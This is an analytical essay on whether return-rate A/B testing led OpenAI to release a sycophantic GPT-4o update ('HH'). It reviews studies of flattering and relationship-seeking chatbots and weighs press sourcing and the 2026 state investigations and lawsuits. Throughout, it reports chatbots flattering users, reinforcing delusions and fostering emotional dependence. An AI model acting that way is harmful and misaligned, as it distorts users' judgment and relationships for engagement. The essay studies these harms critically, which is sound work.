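Return rates do have an advantage over many other measures of use, which can rise when a product gets worse. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment on Microsoft's search engine, Bing, in which a bug gave some users very poor results. Searches per user rose by more than 10% because people had to search again. Revenue per user rose by more than 30% because they clicked on more ads, which looked good beside the bad results. If Bing had judged the experiment by either number, it would have adopted the worse results.

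The Microsoft team split the monthly number of searches into three parts:

searches per month = users per month × sessions per user × searches per session

A session is a period of activity that ends after the person has done nothing on the site for 30 minutes. In an experiment, the company decides how many users each version gets, so the number of users can't help it choose a version. The number of searches per session is hard to interpret, because a rise may mean that people are struggling and a fall may mean that they have given up. The team therefore tried to increase sessions per user, because it expected satisfied people to come back more often.

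This is close to a return rate, but it also counts repeat visits on the same day. Someone who uses Bing in the morning, at lunch and in the evening adds three sessions, while a next-day return rate would count that person once.

The same reasoning applies to a chatbot. Messages per session could rise because the answers are bad, or because every answer ends with another question. A version increases visits only if it leaves people willing to open the app again. A bad experience can also keep people away for months. Kohavi and colleagues found that groups affected by a different bug had still not fully recovered three months later. If HH had mainly wasted people's time, daily return might well have exposed the problem, even if HH had increased the number of messages.

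Experiments are also a useful check on the judgment of the people who build a product. Only a third of the ideas Microsoft tested improved the measure they were meant to improve. A company that relied only on its designers' instincts would release many changes that did nothing or made things worse.

But the case for using repeat visits as a measure depends on satisfied users having been served well. This is often true of search engines, since someone looking for a shop's opening hours can usually tell whether they have found them. Advice about a quarrel with a sister is much harder to judge. A user may be delighted with an answer that makes the quarrel worse, and may return to ask for more advice.

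### Do people go back to a chatbot that flatters them?

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this with that kind of quarrel. They asked 800 people to recall a real conflict and discuss it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Half the chatbots had instructions to treat the person's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the others to treat them as the opposite. Both kinds were versions of GPT-4o, and the approving one endorsed people's actions about as often as leading commercial models do.

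Afterwards, participants rated from 1 to 7 how likely they were to use the model again for similar questions. The average rating was 13% higher for the approving model. Its users were also 25% more convinced that they had been right and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They did not seem to realise that it was flattering them, since they described it as objective or fair about as often as users of the disapproving model did.

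The 13% figure means that the average rating rose from roughly 4.7 to 5.3 on a seven-point scale, not that 13% more people came back. The researchers asked people about their intentions and did not observe whether anyone returned.

The team found the same 13% difference in an experiment with 804 people who only imagined being in a dispute and read a single reply. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the version published in *Science* in March 2026, added a third experiment with 801 people. The researchers told some participants that a human had written the reply. People were more willing to return to a flattering adviser whether they thought it was a human or an AI.

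All three experiments compared approval with disapproval, so part of the difference may come from people avoiding a chatbot that scolds them. The researchers acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison, partly because participants often took neutral replies as approval. This limits how far the result applies to HH. The other finalists presumably didn't tell users that their behaviour was morally unacceptable, so the finalists probably differed much less than the chatbots in the experiments.

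In a later study, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people talked briefly to three unlabelled chatbots in random order. One flattered them, one was neutral and one questioned their views. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the flattering one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it more often said that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging chatbot more often said that it gave the most objective advice.

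So nearly half of the participants preferred a chatbot that did not flatter them. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) also found mixed reactions in users' discussions of ChatGPT. Users expressed serious concerns about sycophancy in about 9.5% of the discussions. Some felt that the chatbot's feedback meant nothing if it would approve of any position, and others lost confidence in their own work when they realised it had been flattering them. But some users valued the support. Flattery may bring back some people and drive away others, and the return rate would show only the net effect.

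Chai Research, a company that openly tried to make its chatbots more engaging, provides better evidence about whether people return. Its app offers chatbots that play friends, mentors and fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes a separate program trained to predict from past conversations which replies would keep people talking. The chatbot wrote several possible replies to each message, and the program picked the one with the highest score. In A/B tests, this made conversations up to 70% longer. In tests that followed new users for 30 days, with at least 10,000 people in each group, it raised retention by more than 30%.

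That 30% is relative to the version without the program, so a 10% return rate, for example, would have risen to more than 13%. The result shows that a company can bring many more people back by choosing replies for their appeal. But Chai didn't measure how much the chosen replies flattered users, and people use its app for entertainment.

The studies of flattery measured what people said they would do, and Chai's data on actual behavior didn't isolate the effect of flattery. A convincing experiment would randomly give people more or less flattering versions of the same model and count how many came back over several months. OpenAI's test of HH was a little like this, but HH probably differed from the other candidates in more ways than its flattery.

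### Novelty and the length of a test

People may also return simply because something is new. This novelty effect is a temporary rise in use while people explore a change. Kohavi and colleagues describe one at Microsoft, when the link to its email service Hotmail began to open in a separate window. Users were probably surprised and clicked the link several times. The extra clicks partly faded, but the change still had a positive long-term effect.

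A short test can therefore lead a company to choose the wrong version. Suppose a candidate raises the return rate by 0.8 points in its first week and lowers it by 0.2 points in every later week. The candidate would look better in a one-week test, but over 13 weeks it would lower the average return rate by about 0.12 points.

True novelty effects seem rarer than people suppose. Kohavi and colleagues found no experiment in which a statistically significant result later became significant in the opposite direction. It was more common for a positive effect to grow. Many apparent trends were due to chance, because results from the first few days are unreliable. Even when two versions are identical, the first day's result has a 67% chance of falling outside the range that would be normal by the end of a three-week test.

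Their experience is a point in OpenAI's favour, because it suggests that an early lead in returns usually lasts. But the experiments they describe mostly changed web pages and search results, and people may take longer to tire of a model's personality than to get used to a link.

Ibrahim and colleagues tested this over three weeks. They randomly assigned 1,364 people to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day. The flattering chatbot's users felt more understood than the neutral one's from the start, and the difference grew. Both groups were more willing to ask friends and family for advice than to ask the chatbot, but the gap was smaller for the flattering chatbot's users throughout the study. If users quickly tired of flattery, as Kelsey Piper suggested when HH came out, these effects should have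 faded.

The study also found a possible downside. People who used the flattering chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, though they did not spend less time with others. The difference in satisfaction is small, but a company that measured only whether people came back to its chatbot would miss it.

Warmth may work differently. In another trial, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) altered an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, to make it seek a relationship with users more or less strongly. The relationship-seeking versions joked, claimed to have feelings and talked about themselves. Just over 2,000 British adults talked to one of five versions every weekday for four weeks.

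In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth session, the difference had shrunk to 4 points. Yet people with the warmer versions were sadder when their conversations ended, and this gap grew over the month. They were also more interested in having an AI companion in future. Of all participants, 23% grew more attached to the chatbot while liking it less.

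The trial's results bear on OpenAI's claim that people return because ChatGPT is useful. Participants wanted more of the relationship-seeking versions even though they did not find them more helpful than the colder ones, and the versions had no measurable effect on their emotional or social health. However, everyone in the trial was told when to talk to the chatbot, so it couldn't show whether attachment would have brought them back on their own.

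Interest and attachment peaked with a moderately relationship-seeking version and fell with versions that were more so. A company that chose versions by return rate might therefore end up with a pleasant, moderately warm one that few people complained about. Its warmth would be harder to notice than the absurd praise that led to HH's withdrawal.

A longer test would help distinguish a lasting effect from novelty, but it is harder to run. Chai had to keep each group on the same chatbot for 30 days to measure 30-day retention. Microsoft considered a week the minimum because people behave differently on different days of the week. Extending a test also doesn't always make its result more precise. Kohavi and colleagues found that the margin of error for sessions per user hardly shrank over time, so more precision required more users each day.

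Earlier tests can also affect later ones. At Microsoft, the effects of one seven-week experiment took about three weeks to fade after it ended. If OpenAI reused the same groups of users, people who had recently used a flattering version might react differently to the next one. The usual solution is to assign people to new random groups for every test.

### Heavy use and wellbeing

In March 2025, OpenAI and MIT published research on whether ChatGPT use was associated with better or worse wellbeing. The research did not test whether one version brought more people back than another. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025) reports both parts of it. In November 2024, OpenAI surveyed users of Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to the chatbot aloud. Of the 4,076 responses, 1,743 came from people who had been among the feature's 1,000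 heaviest users on at least one day, and the rest came from a random sample of its users.

The survey found that heavy users were only slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend, and only slightly more upset by changes to its voice or personality. People chose whether to answer, so those with strong feelings about the chatbot may have been more likely to take part.

The stronger evidence about wellbeing comes from the 28-day trial, in which participants had to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers recruited 2,539 people, and 981 completed the trial. The researchers randomly assigned participants to nine groups, which combined three versions of ChatGPT (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) with three kinds of conversation (personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked).

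*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the full report of the trial, found that participants used the chatbot for an average of 5.3 minutes a day, though one averaged almost 28 minutes. People who spent more time with it were lonelier at the end, socialised less, depended on it more emotionally and showed more signs of compulsive use. These links remained after the researchers adjusted for people's scores earlier in the study.

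They still don't prove that heavy use caused the problems, because participants chose how long to talk. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether people would have been better off without one. More than half of the recruits also didn't finish, and they may have differed from those who did.

One part of the trial allows a fairer comparison because the researchers assigned the voices at random. People with the engaging voice used ChatGPT for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 5.6 minutes for the neutral voice and 4.4 for text, and the voice's design probably caused much of this extra use. Yet the engaging voice did not lead to worse outcomes overall. A change that makes people use a chatbot more is therefore not necessarily harmful, at least when the increase is small and lasts only a month.

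The trial also provides little evidence about return rates, because everyone had agreed to come back every day and the researchers paid $100 to those who finished. People differed instead in how much time they spent. A writer can cite the trial as a reason to worry about very heavy use, but not as evidence that a version with a higher return rate is worse for people.

*Living with AI Companions* (2026) twice surveyed 439 people who used social chatbots. Those who mainly used a chatbot for companionship at the first survey tended to use it more intensively by the second, but they were no more likely than others to still be using one. A return rate could miss this increase in intensity.

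### How strongly can A/B tests shape a model?

Even if return rates sometimes reward flattery, there is reason to expect their influence to be weak, because each choice between finished versions yields far less information than training does.

But a choice can carry little information and still have large consequences. One bit is enough to choose the more flattering of two finished models, which hundreds of millions of people will then use. The likely effect depends on how much the candidates differ and how closely the trait goes with the test result:

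expected change in a trait = winner's lead × correlation with the test result × spread of the trait

The winner's lead is the number of standard deviations by which the best test result typically exceeds the average. The spread is the trait's standard deviation among the candidates. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the share of flattering answers has a spread of 5 percentage points and a correlation of 0.5 with the measured return rate.

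| Candidates | Information from the choice | Winner's lead | Expected increase in flattering answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 bit | 0.56 | 1.4 points |
| 5 | 2.3 bits | 1.16 | 2.9 points |
| 100 | 6.6 bits | 2.51 | 6.3 points |

Testing 100 candidates instead of five would only about double the effect, and repeating the choice matters more. If a company picked the best of five in each of ten updates, and each new set of candidates started from the previous winner, flattering answers could increase by 29 points.

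That is close to a worst case, because it happens only if engineers keep whatever made each winning version more flattering and nobody corrects the drift.

Small tests would also weaken the effect. Suppose the true return rates of the five candidates have a standard deviation of 0.3 points. With 100,000 users per candidate, the winner's true rate would on average be 0.31 points higher than that of a candidate picked at random. With 1,000 users each, it would be only 0.07 points higher, because most of the difference between the measured rates would be due to chance. OpenAI said its April 2025 test was small.

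In its experiment, Chai made such a choice every time its chatbot answered, picking from a few possible replies, and many more people came back. This happened even though each choice carried little information and the process never altered the chatbot's own training. OpenAI releases new versions far less often than Chai made these choices, so selection by A/B test should influence ChatGPT much less.

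The effect of choosing a particular release, such as HH, depends mainly on how flattering the alternatives were. OpenAI could measure this by running the same sycophancy test on HH and the versions it rejected, if it still has them.

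## How well sourced are the claims, and have official inquiries tested them?

OpenAI has not published test results for HH or for the versions it rejected, so outsiders depend on what employees told reporters and what the company has admitted. The quality of this evidence varies widely, even within one paragraph of the Times article by Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

### Who is behind each claim

| Claim | Number and kind of sources |
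|---|---|
| OpenAI pays attention to whether people return | A company document (August 2025), a named executive and a named spokesperson |
| An outside firm began measuring ChatGPT's use in early 2023 | One named executive, Turley |
| By April 2025, daily and weekly return had become "an important measuring stick" | The Times reporters' own summary |
| Users in the A/B test preferred HH's answers | Four anonymous employees; a company document (May 2025) reports good results with users |
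| Users in the test were more likely to return to HH daily | Four anonymous employees |
| Expert testers had doubts about HH before its release | One anonymous employee; a company document (May 2025) |
| Model Behavior created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy | Three anonymous employees |
| "Performance metrics won out over vibes" | The Times reporters' own summary; a company document (May 2025) supports its substance |
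| OpenAI replaced HH with GG | The Times reporters' own statement; company documents confirm a return to the previous version but don't use the name |
| Training on user signals produced a "wow" rise in daily use | One anonymous person who worked on the model, quoted in the Journal |
| Turley declared a "Code Orange" in October 2025 | Four anonymous employees with access to Slack |
| OpenAI aimed to raise daily active users by 5% | The Times reporters' description of an internal memo |

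The reporters wrote the line "Performance metrics won out over vibes," but it is easy to mistake for an employee's remark, so a writer who quotes it should credit the reporters. OpenAI's May 2025 post supports the claim, but "performance metrics" could mean clicks, preferences, return rates or scores on intelligence tests.

No company document backs up the most important claim, that people came back to HH more often.

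### How far to trust the sourcing

Hill and Valentino-DeVries spoke to more than 40 current and former employees, which counts in the article's favour. But the article also covers Replika, the study with MIT and the launch of GPT-5, and they attribute the result about daily return to only four employees, so it would be wrong to write that more than 40 described how OpenAI chose HH.

The Times does not report how the four employees learned of the test result, which affects how strongly their agreement supports the claim. If each employee had a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that all four were wrong would be 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000, provided they had studied the data separately and their mistakes were unrelated. If they had all heard the result from the same colleague at the same meeting, the chance would still be 1 in 10.

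The named executives provide less evidence than their seniority suggests. Turley confirmed on the record that OpenAI measured how often people used ChatGPT and that he felt an urgent need to fix HH. The article does not quote him on the A/B test or the decision to release HH.

OpenAI's own admission is stronger evidence. The company published it more than six months before the Times article, so the newspaper's investigation cannot have shaped it, and companies seldom admit to mistakes they didn't make. But the admission also makes some of the later interviews less valuable as evidence. Anyone who spoke to the Times could have read the company's post first, and a person who described the testers' doubts may partly have been recalling the post. The claim about daily return doesn't have this weakness, because the post never mentions return rates, so the four employees must have learned about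 them elsewhere.

Hindsight is a more general problem. By November 2025 HH was a well-known embarrassment, and OpenAI was facing five wrongful death lawsuits. People who had doubted the update therefore had more reason to recall and share their views than people who had supported it. The anonymous member of Model Behavior was describing an episode in which their own team had been right. Some of the people who spoke with OpenAI's approval were working to make ChatGPT safer, so they had an interest in showing that the company had recognised the problem and was dealing with it.

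The Journal's article appeared about two weeks after the Times's, but the two may not be independent confirmation of each other. Both newspapers relied on anonymous insiders, and probably few people knew in detail how OpenAI trained and tested GPT-4o, so some may have spoken to both. Even if no one did, the articles mostly support different claims, since the Journal's "wow" quotation was not about HH in particular.

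OpenAI had a chance to contest the Times's account before publication. Its spokesperson, Hannah Wong, commented on returning users and on safeguards in long conversations, but the reporters quote no denial from her about HH. The Khaleej Times reprint, published a week after the original, has no correction. This doesn't show that OpenAI agrees, because a company facing lawsuits has good legal reasons to say little, and a correction could have come later. A reporter would need to check the Times's own page and ask the company before writing that OpenAI has never disputed the account.

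### The Times's lawsuit against OpenAI

The New York Times sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in December 2023, accusing them of using millions of its articles without permission to train their models. It was therefore investigating a company it was also suing for money. Times articles about OpenAI often include a note about the lawsuit. The Khaleej Times reprint has no such note, but it also lacks at least one other passage, so the note may have been in the original.

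Anyone relying on the article should briefly mention the lawsuit, but it is a fairly weak reason to distrust the reporting. The case is about copyright, and whether a flattering version of ChatGPT did well in an A/B test has no obvious bearing on it. The article also includes praise for OpenAI. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist who helped compare GPT-5 with GPT-4o, told the reporters that some of the newer model's recommendations were "truly beautifully done".

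The Journal's owner, News Corp, agreed in 2024 to license its publications' content to OpenAI, but the Journal's account of user signals is no more favorable to OpenAI than the Times's account of HH.

### How other outlets strengthened the claims

Many readers know the Times's findings only from summaries, some of which go further than the original. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* summarizes the investigation in a few hundred words. *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, a post on the technology discussion site Slashdot, consists mostly of quotations from the Times.

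| The Times | The retelling | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Return rates had become "an important measuring stick" | They became "the key success metrics" (The Decoder) | One important measure became the main one |
| Users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to return daily | HH became the favourite "because users returned more frequently" (The Decoder) | The preference disappeared, and returning became the reason |
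| Model Behavior said HH "felt off" | The team "warned against the release" (The Decoder) | An impression became a recommendation |
| "Performance metrics won out over vibes" | The team was "overruled when A/B testing showed users kept coming back" (Slashdot) | A summary of the outcome became a decision against the team, with a single cause |

Any of these changes may be accurate, but the Times did not report them. Together they make the story much simpler, with experts advising OpenAI not to release HH and the company releasing it anyway to bring people back. The Decoder also writes that "management" approved the release to prioritise engagement metrics, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries do not say who made the decision or why.

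The Times's language probably encouraged some of this. The article opens with a company that "turns a dial" on its product and "inadvertently" destabilises some of its users, and later says OpenAI turned a dial that made usage go up. The Decoder says OpenAI turned the dial *to drive* return rates, which presents an effect as the purpose, though it still describes the harm to vulnerable users as unintentional. The image was misleading even in the Times, because a dial is a single control that somebody turns deliberately, whereas the April update combined many changes.

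The comments under the Slashdot post go further still. One reader wrote that, according to the story, the company did the wrong thing "with wide open eyes". Another wrote that OpenAI designed the model to create the problem. In the original article, one employee said that a team thought HH felt off.

Such claims can also be mistaken for new evidence when someone repeats them. For example, Zoë Hitzig, the researcher who resigned over ChatGPT's ads, cited press reports about OpenAI's efforts to increase daily users. A writer should check whether a second source is repeating the first before counting it as separate evidence.

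### The subpoena of June 2026

Unlike reporters, state attorneys general, the chief legal officers of the US states, can demand OpenAI's test results. On 12 June 2026, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal order to hand over information, on behalf of a coalition of states.

The size of the coalition is uncertain, so "a coalition of states" is a safer description than "42 states". Harvey (2026) gives the figure of 42 in the headline *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*, but Condon (2026), in the Associated Press report *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*, refers only to "several states". The news agency had emailed a dozen attorneys general for details and received no replies.

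Much of the public information about the subpoena's contents comes from the Journal, which broke the story. Ynetnews' *IPO-bound OpenAI hit with new probe over ChatGPT safety practices*, citing the Journal, reports that New York wanted documents on how OpenAI keeps users engaged and encourages them to continue using its service. The subpoena also covered sycophancy, advertising, consumer and health data, and the company's policies on minors and older adults. *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*, from the legal newsletter The Innovation Attorney, lists retention among the subjects and argues that sycophancy was included because of the April 2025 update.

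Those requests would probably cover the records that could test the Times's account. Documents about continued use could include the return rates from HH's A/B test, and documents about sycophancy could include messages from Model Behavior's Slack channel. Government lawyers may already know by how much HH won if OpenAI has handed over the return rates.

A subpoena only shows what investigators want to find out. They can send one without having evidence of wrongdoing, and they usually keep the documents confidential while they investigate. New York's interest in engagement therefore doesn't make the Times's account any more likely to be true. A later lawsuit, settlement or official report might support the account if it quoted the documents.

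OpenAI did not object publicly. In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026), a spokesperson said the company took the concerns seriously and intended to "engage constructively" with the attorneys general. In the statement that Condon quotes, OpenAI also pointed to its protections for minors and for people in difficulty, but did not discuss how it chooses between model versions.

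The subpoena arrived a few days after OpenAI filed preliminary papers to sell shares to the public. The share prospectus could become another source of information, because a company that goes public has to describe its major legal risks and can be liable for misleading investors. It might well include how many people use ChatGPT or how many subscribers leave, but it is much less likely to include the results of one A/B test from 2025.

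### Florida's lawsuit

Before the coalition acted, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Altman personally on 1 June 2026 in a state court in Highlands County. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) contains ten counts, including unfair and deceptive trade practices, negligence, defective design and public nuisance.

The 83-page complaint never mentions HH, A/B tests or return rates. Its only figure for daily active users is for Loopt, the location-sharing company that Altman ran before OpenAI.

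Florida's complaint does not rely on internal records of ChatGPT's testing either. Florida bases its allegations about the defendants' public statements on personal knowledge. It makes all the others "upon information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for things they believe to be true but cannot vouch for first-hand. The footnotes cite news articles, academic studies, OpenAI's web pages and other people's lawsuits. The news articles include a June 2025 Times article by Hill about users whom ChatGPT had drawn into delusions, but not the later investigation that described HH.

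A few of the public sources contain private OpenAI material. Florida quotes from the diary of Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, which became public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Brockman wrote those entries years before ChatGPT existed, and they are about his own wealth and turning OpenAI into a for-profit company.

#### What Florida alleges about sycophancy

Florida describes sycophancy as a "feature" that OpenAI designed to draw users into ever deeper conversations. According to the complaint, these conversations give OpenAI more training data and lead users to buy more expensive subscriptions.

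The evidence Florida cites for this is mostly about how ChatGPT behaved. The Washington Post analysed 47,000 conversations and found that the chatbot told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no". Steven Adler, the former OpenAI researcher, examined the chats of Allan Brooks, a Canadian whom ChatGPT had convinced he had made a mathematical breakthrough. Adler found that ChatGPT agreed with Brooks in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%.

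These numbers are striking, but they can't show what OpenAI intended. The company had a written rule against flattering users, and OpenAI and the Times both describe HH's sycophancy as a mistake in training. Florida's claim of deliberate design therefore goes much further than anything in the reporting on HH.

Florida may not need to prove that the design was deliberate. Under its consumer protection law, a company acts wilfully if it "knew or should have known" that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. The doubts about HH would be useful evidence of this, since they suggest that OpenAI was warned before the release. But the complaint quotes only OpenAI's brief statement of 29 April 2025, not its 2 May post admitting that it went ahead with the release despite those doubts.

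Georgetown Law had already shown how the May post could support a claim of deception. Its brief contrasts OpenAI's public promises of "rigorous measurement" and "proactive risk mitigation" with the company's later admission that no evaluation in the release process tracked sycophancy.

#### Two passages that could mislead

The complaint quotes OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous", and applies it to the model used by several people who came to harm. They include Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who died by suicide in April 2025. But OpenAI was describing HH, the update it released on 25 April. Florida says Raine died on the day Altman spoke at the TED conference, and it cites a recording of that talk dated 15 April. HH was not yet available, so it cannot have contributed to his death, though earlier versions of GPT-4o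 might have.

Another passage alleges that Altman "personally overruled" safety staff who had asked for more time to test. The allegation concerns the original launch of GPT-4o in May 2024, which Florida says OpenAI brought forward to get ahead of Google. It involves different staff and a release almost a year earlier than the one discussed on Slashdot, so it does not confirm the claim there that OpenAI overruled the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone.

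Florida also alleges that Altman has personally chosen which ChatGPT features go into production. If that applies to model updates, it might help explain who approved HH. The complaint gives no source for the allegation and does not mention the April 2025 decision.

#### OpenAI's response

OpenAI did not immediately respond when the Associated Press asked about the lawsuit, according to the agency's report in Fortune (2026). Later that month, the company commented on two shootings that preceded the lawsuit, in which the alleged gunmen had reportedly asked ChatGPT questions while planning their crimes. Condon reports that the company said its models had repeatedly encouraged the individuals to seek real-world support and that it had cooperated with law enforcement in both cases.

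On 28 September, Florida asked for a temporary injunction, a court order that would restrict the defendants while the case continues. Digital Policy Alert (2026), which tracks government action on technology, lists the case as under deliberation.

### The eight state lawsuits of October 2026

On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. They accuse it of breaking state consumer protection laws by hurting children and deceiving adults, according to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026). *Iowa, Nebraska and six other states are suing OpenAI for endangering children* (Campbell, 2026) describes complaints ranging from ChatGPT's design to OpenAI's recent trouble with rogue AI agents.

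*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), a Platformer report that Newsroom America republished, describes an argument fairly close to the Times's reporting. The states allege that OpenAI engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging so that people would trust it, and then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions and giving dangerous advice. This allegation is about how OpenAI designed its product, not whether it chose between finished versions by their return rates. Levy's account of the lawsuits does not mention return rates, A/B tests or HH.

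The eight complaints are public. *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (2026), a post on Chat GPT Is Eating the World, a site that tracks lawsuits against AI companies, links to all of them. A writer should search a complaint for terms such as "A/B", "retention" and "return" before citing it in connection with HH.

The source of the allegations matters just as much. Quotations from emails or Slack messages, blacked-out passages, or Bates numbers (the references that lawyers stamp on each page of the documents they exchange) would suggest that a state had obtained internal documents. A complaint with this kind of evidence could reveal something new about April 2025, but one whose footnotes lead back to the Times would add nothing to the accounts of the four anonymous employees the newspaper cited. This would be true however many states sued, especially as the eight announced their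 lawsuits together and may have shared their research.

OpenAI's response to the lawsuits dealt mainly with young people. The company said it had built protections for them into ChatGPT and would keep improving those protections. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company wanted to work with states on rules that "apply to the entire AI industry". OpenAI also said that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT do so for learning, information, skill-building or productivity, and that teenagers spend an average of less than 15 minutes a day on it.

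An average like that can obscure heavy use by a small group. If 980 out of 1,000 teenagers used ChatGPT for 10 minutes a day and the other 20 used it for four hours, the average would be 14.6 minutes. The figure also doesn't show how often teenagers return.

The states' filings so far are allegations, and an early win in court would not necessarily turn them into findings. When a company asks a US judge to dismiss a case, the judge generally assumes that the facts alleged in the complaint are true and decides only whether they would justify a lawsuit. A judge could therefore allow a case against OpenAI to proceed without accepting the state's account of ChatGPT.

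Lawsuits properly test the evidence only at a later stage, when each side can demand the other's documents and question its witnesses under oath. Chat GPT Is Eating the World unofficially counts around 80 injury and state lawsuits against OpenAI in the United States, but many cases settle before that stage. In August 2026, Meta ended a trial over teenagers' use of social media with a settlement that Levy puts at $18 billion. OpenAI could also settle with the states before any court examines how it chose HH.
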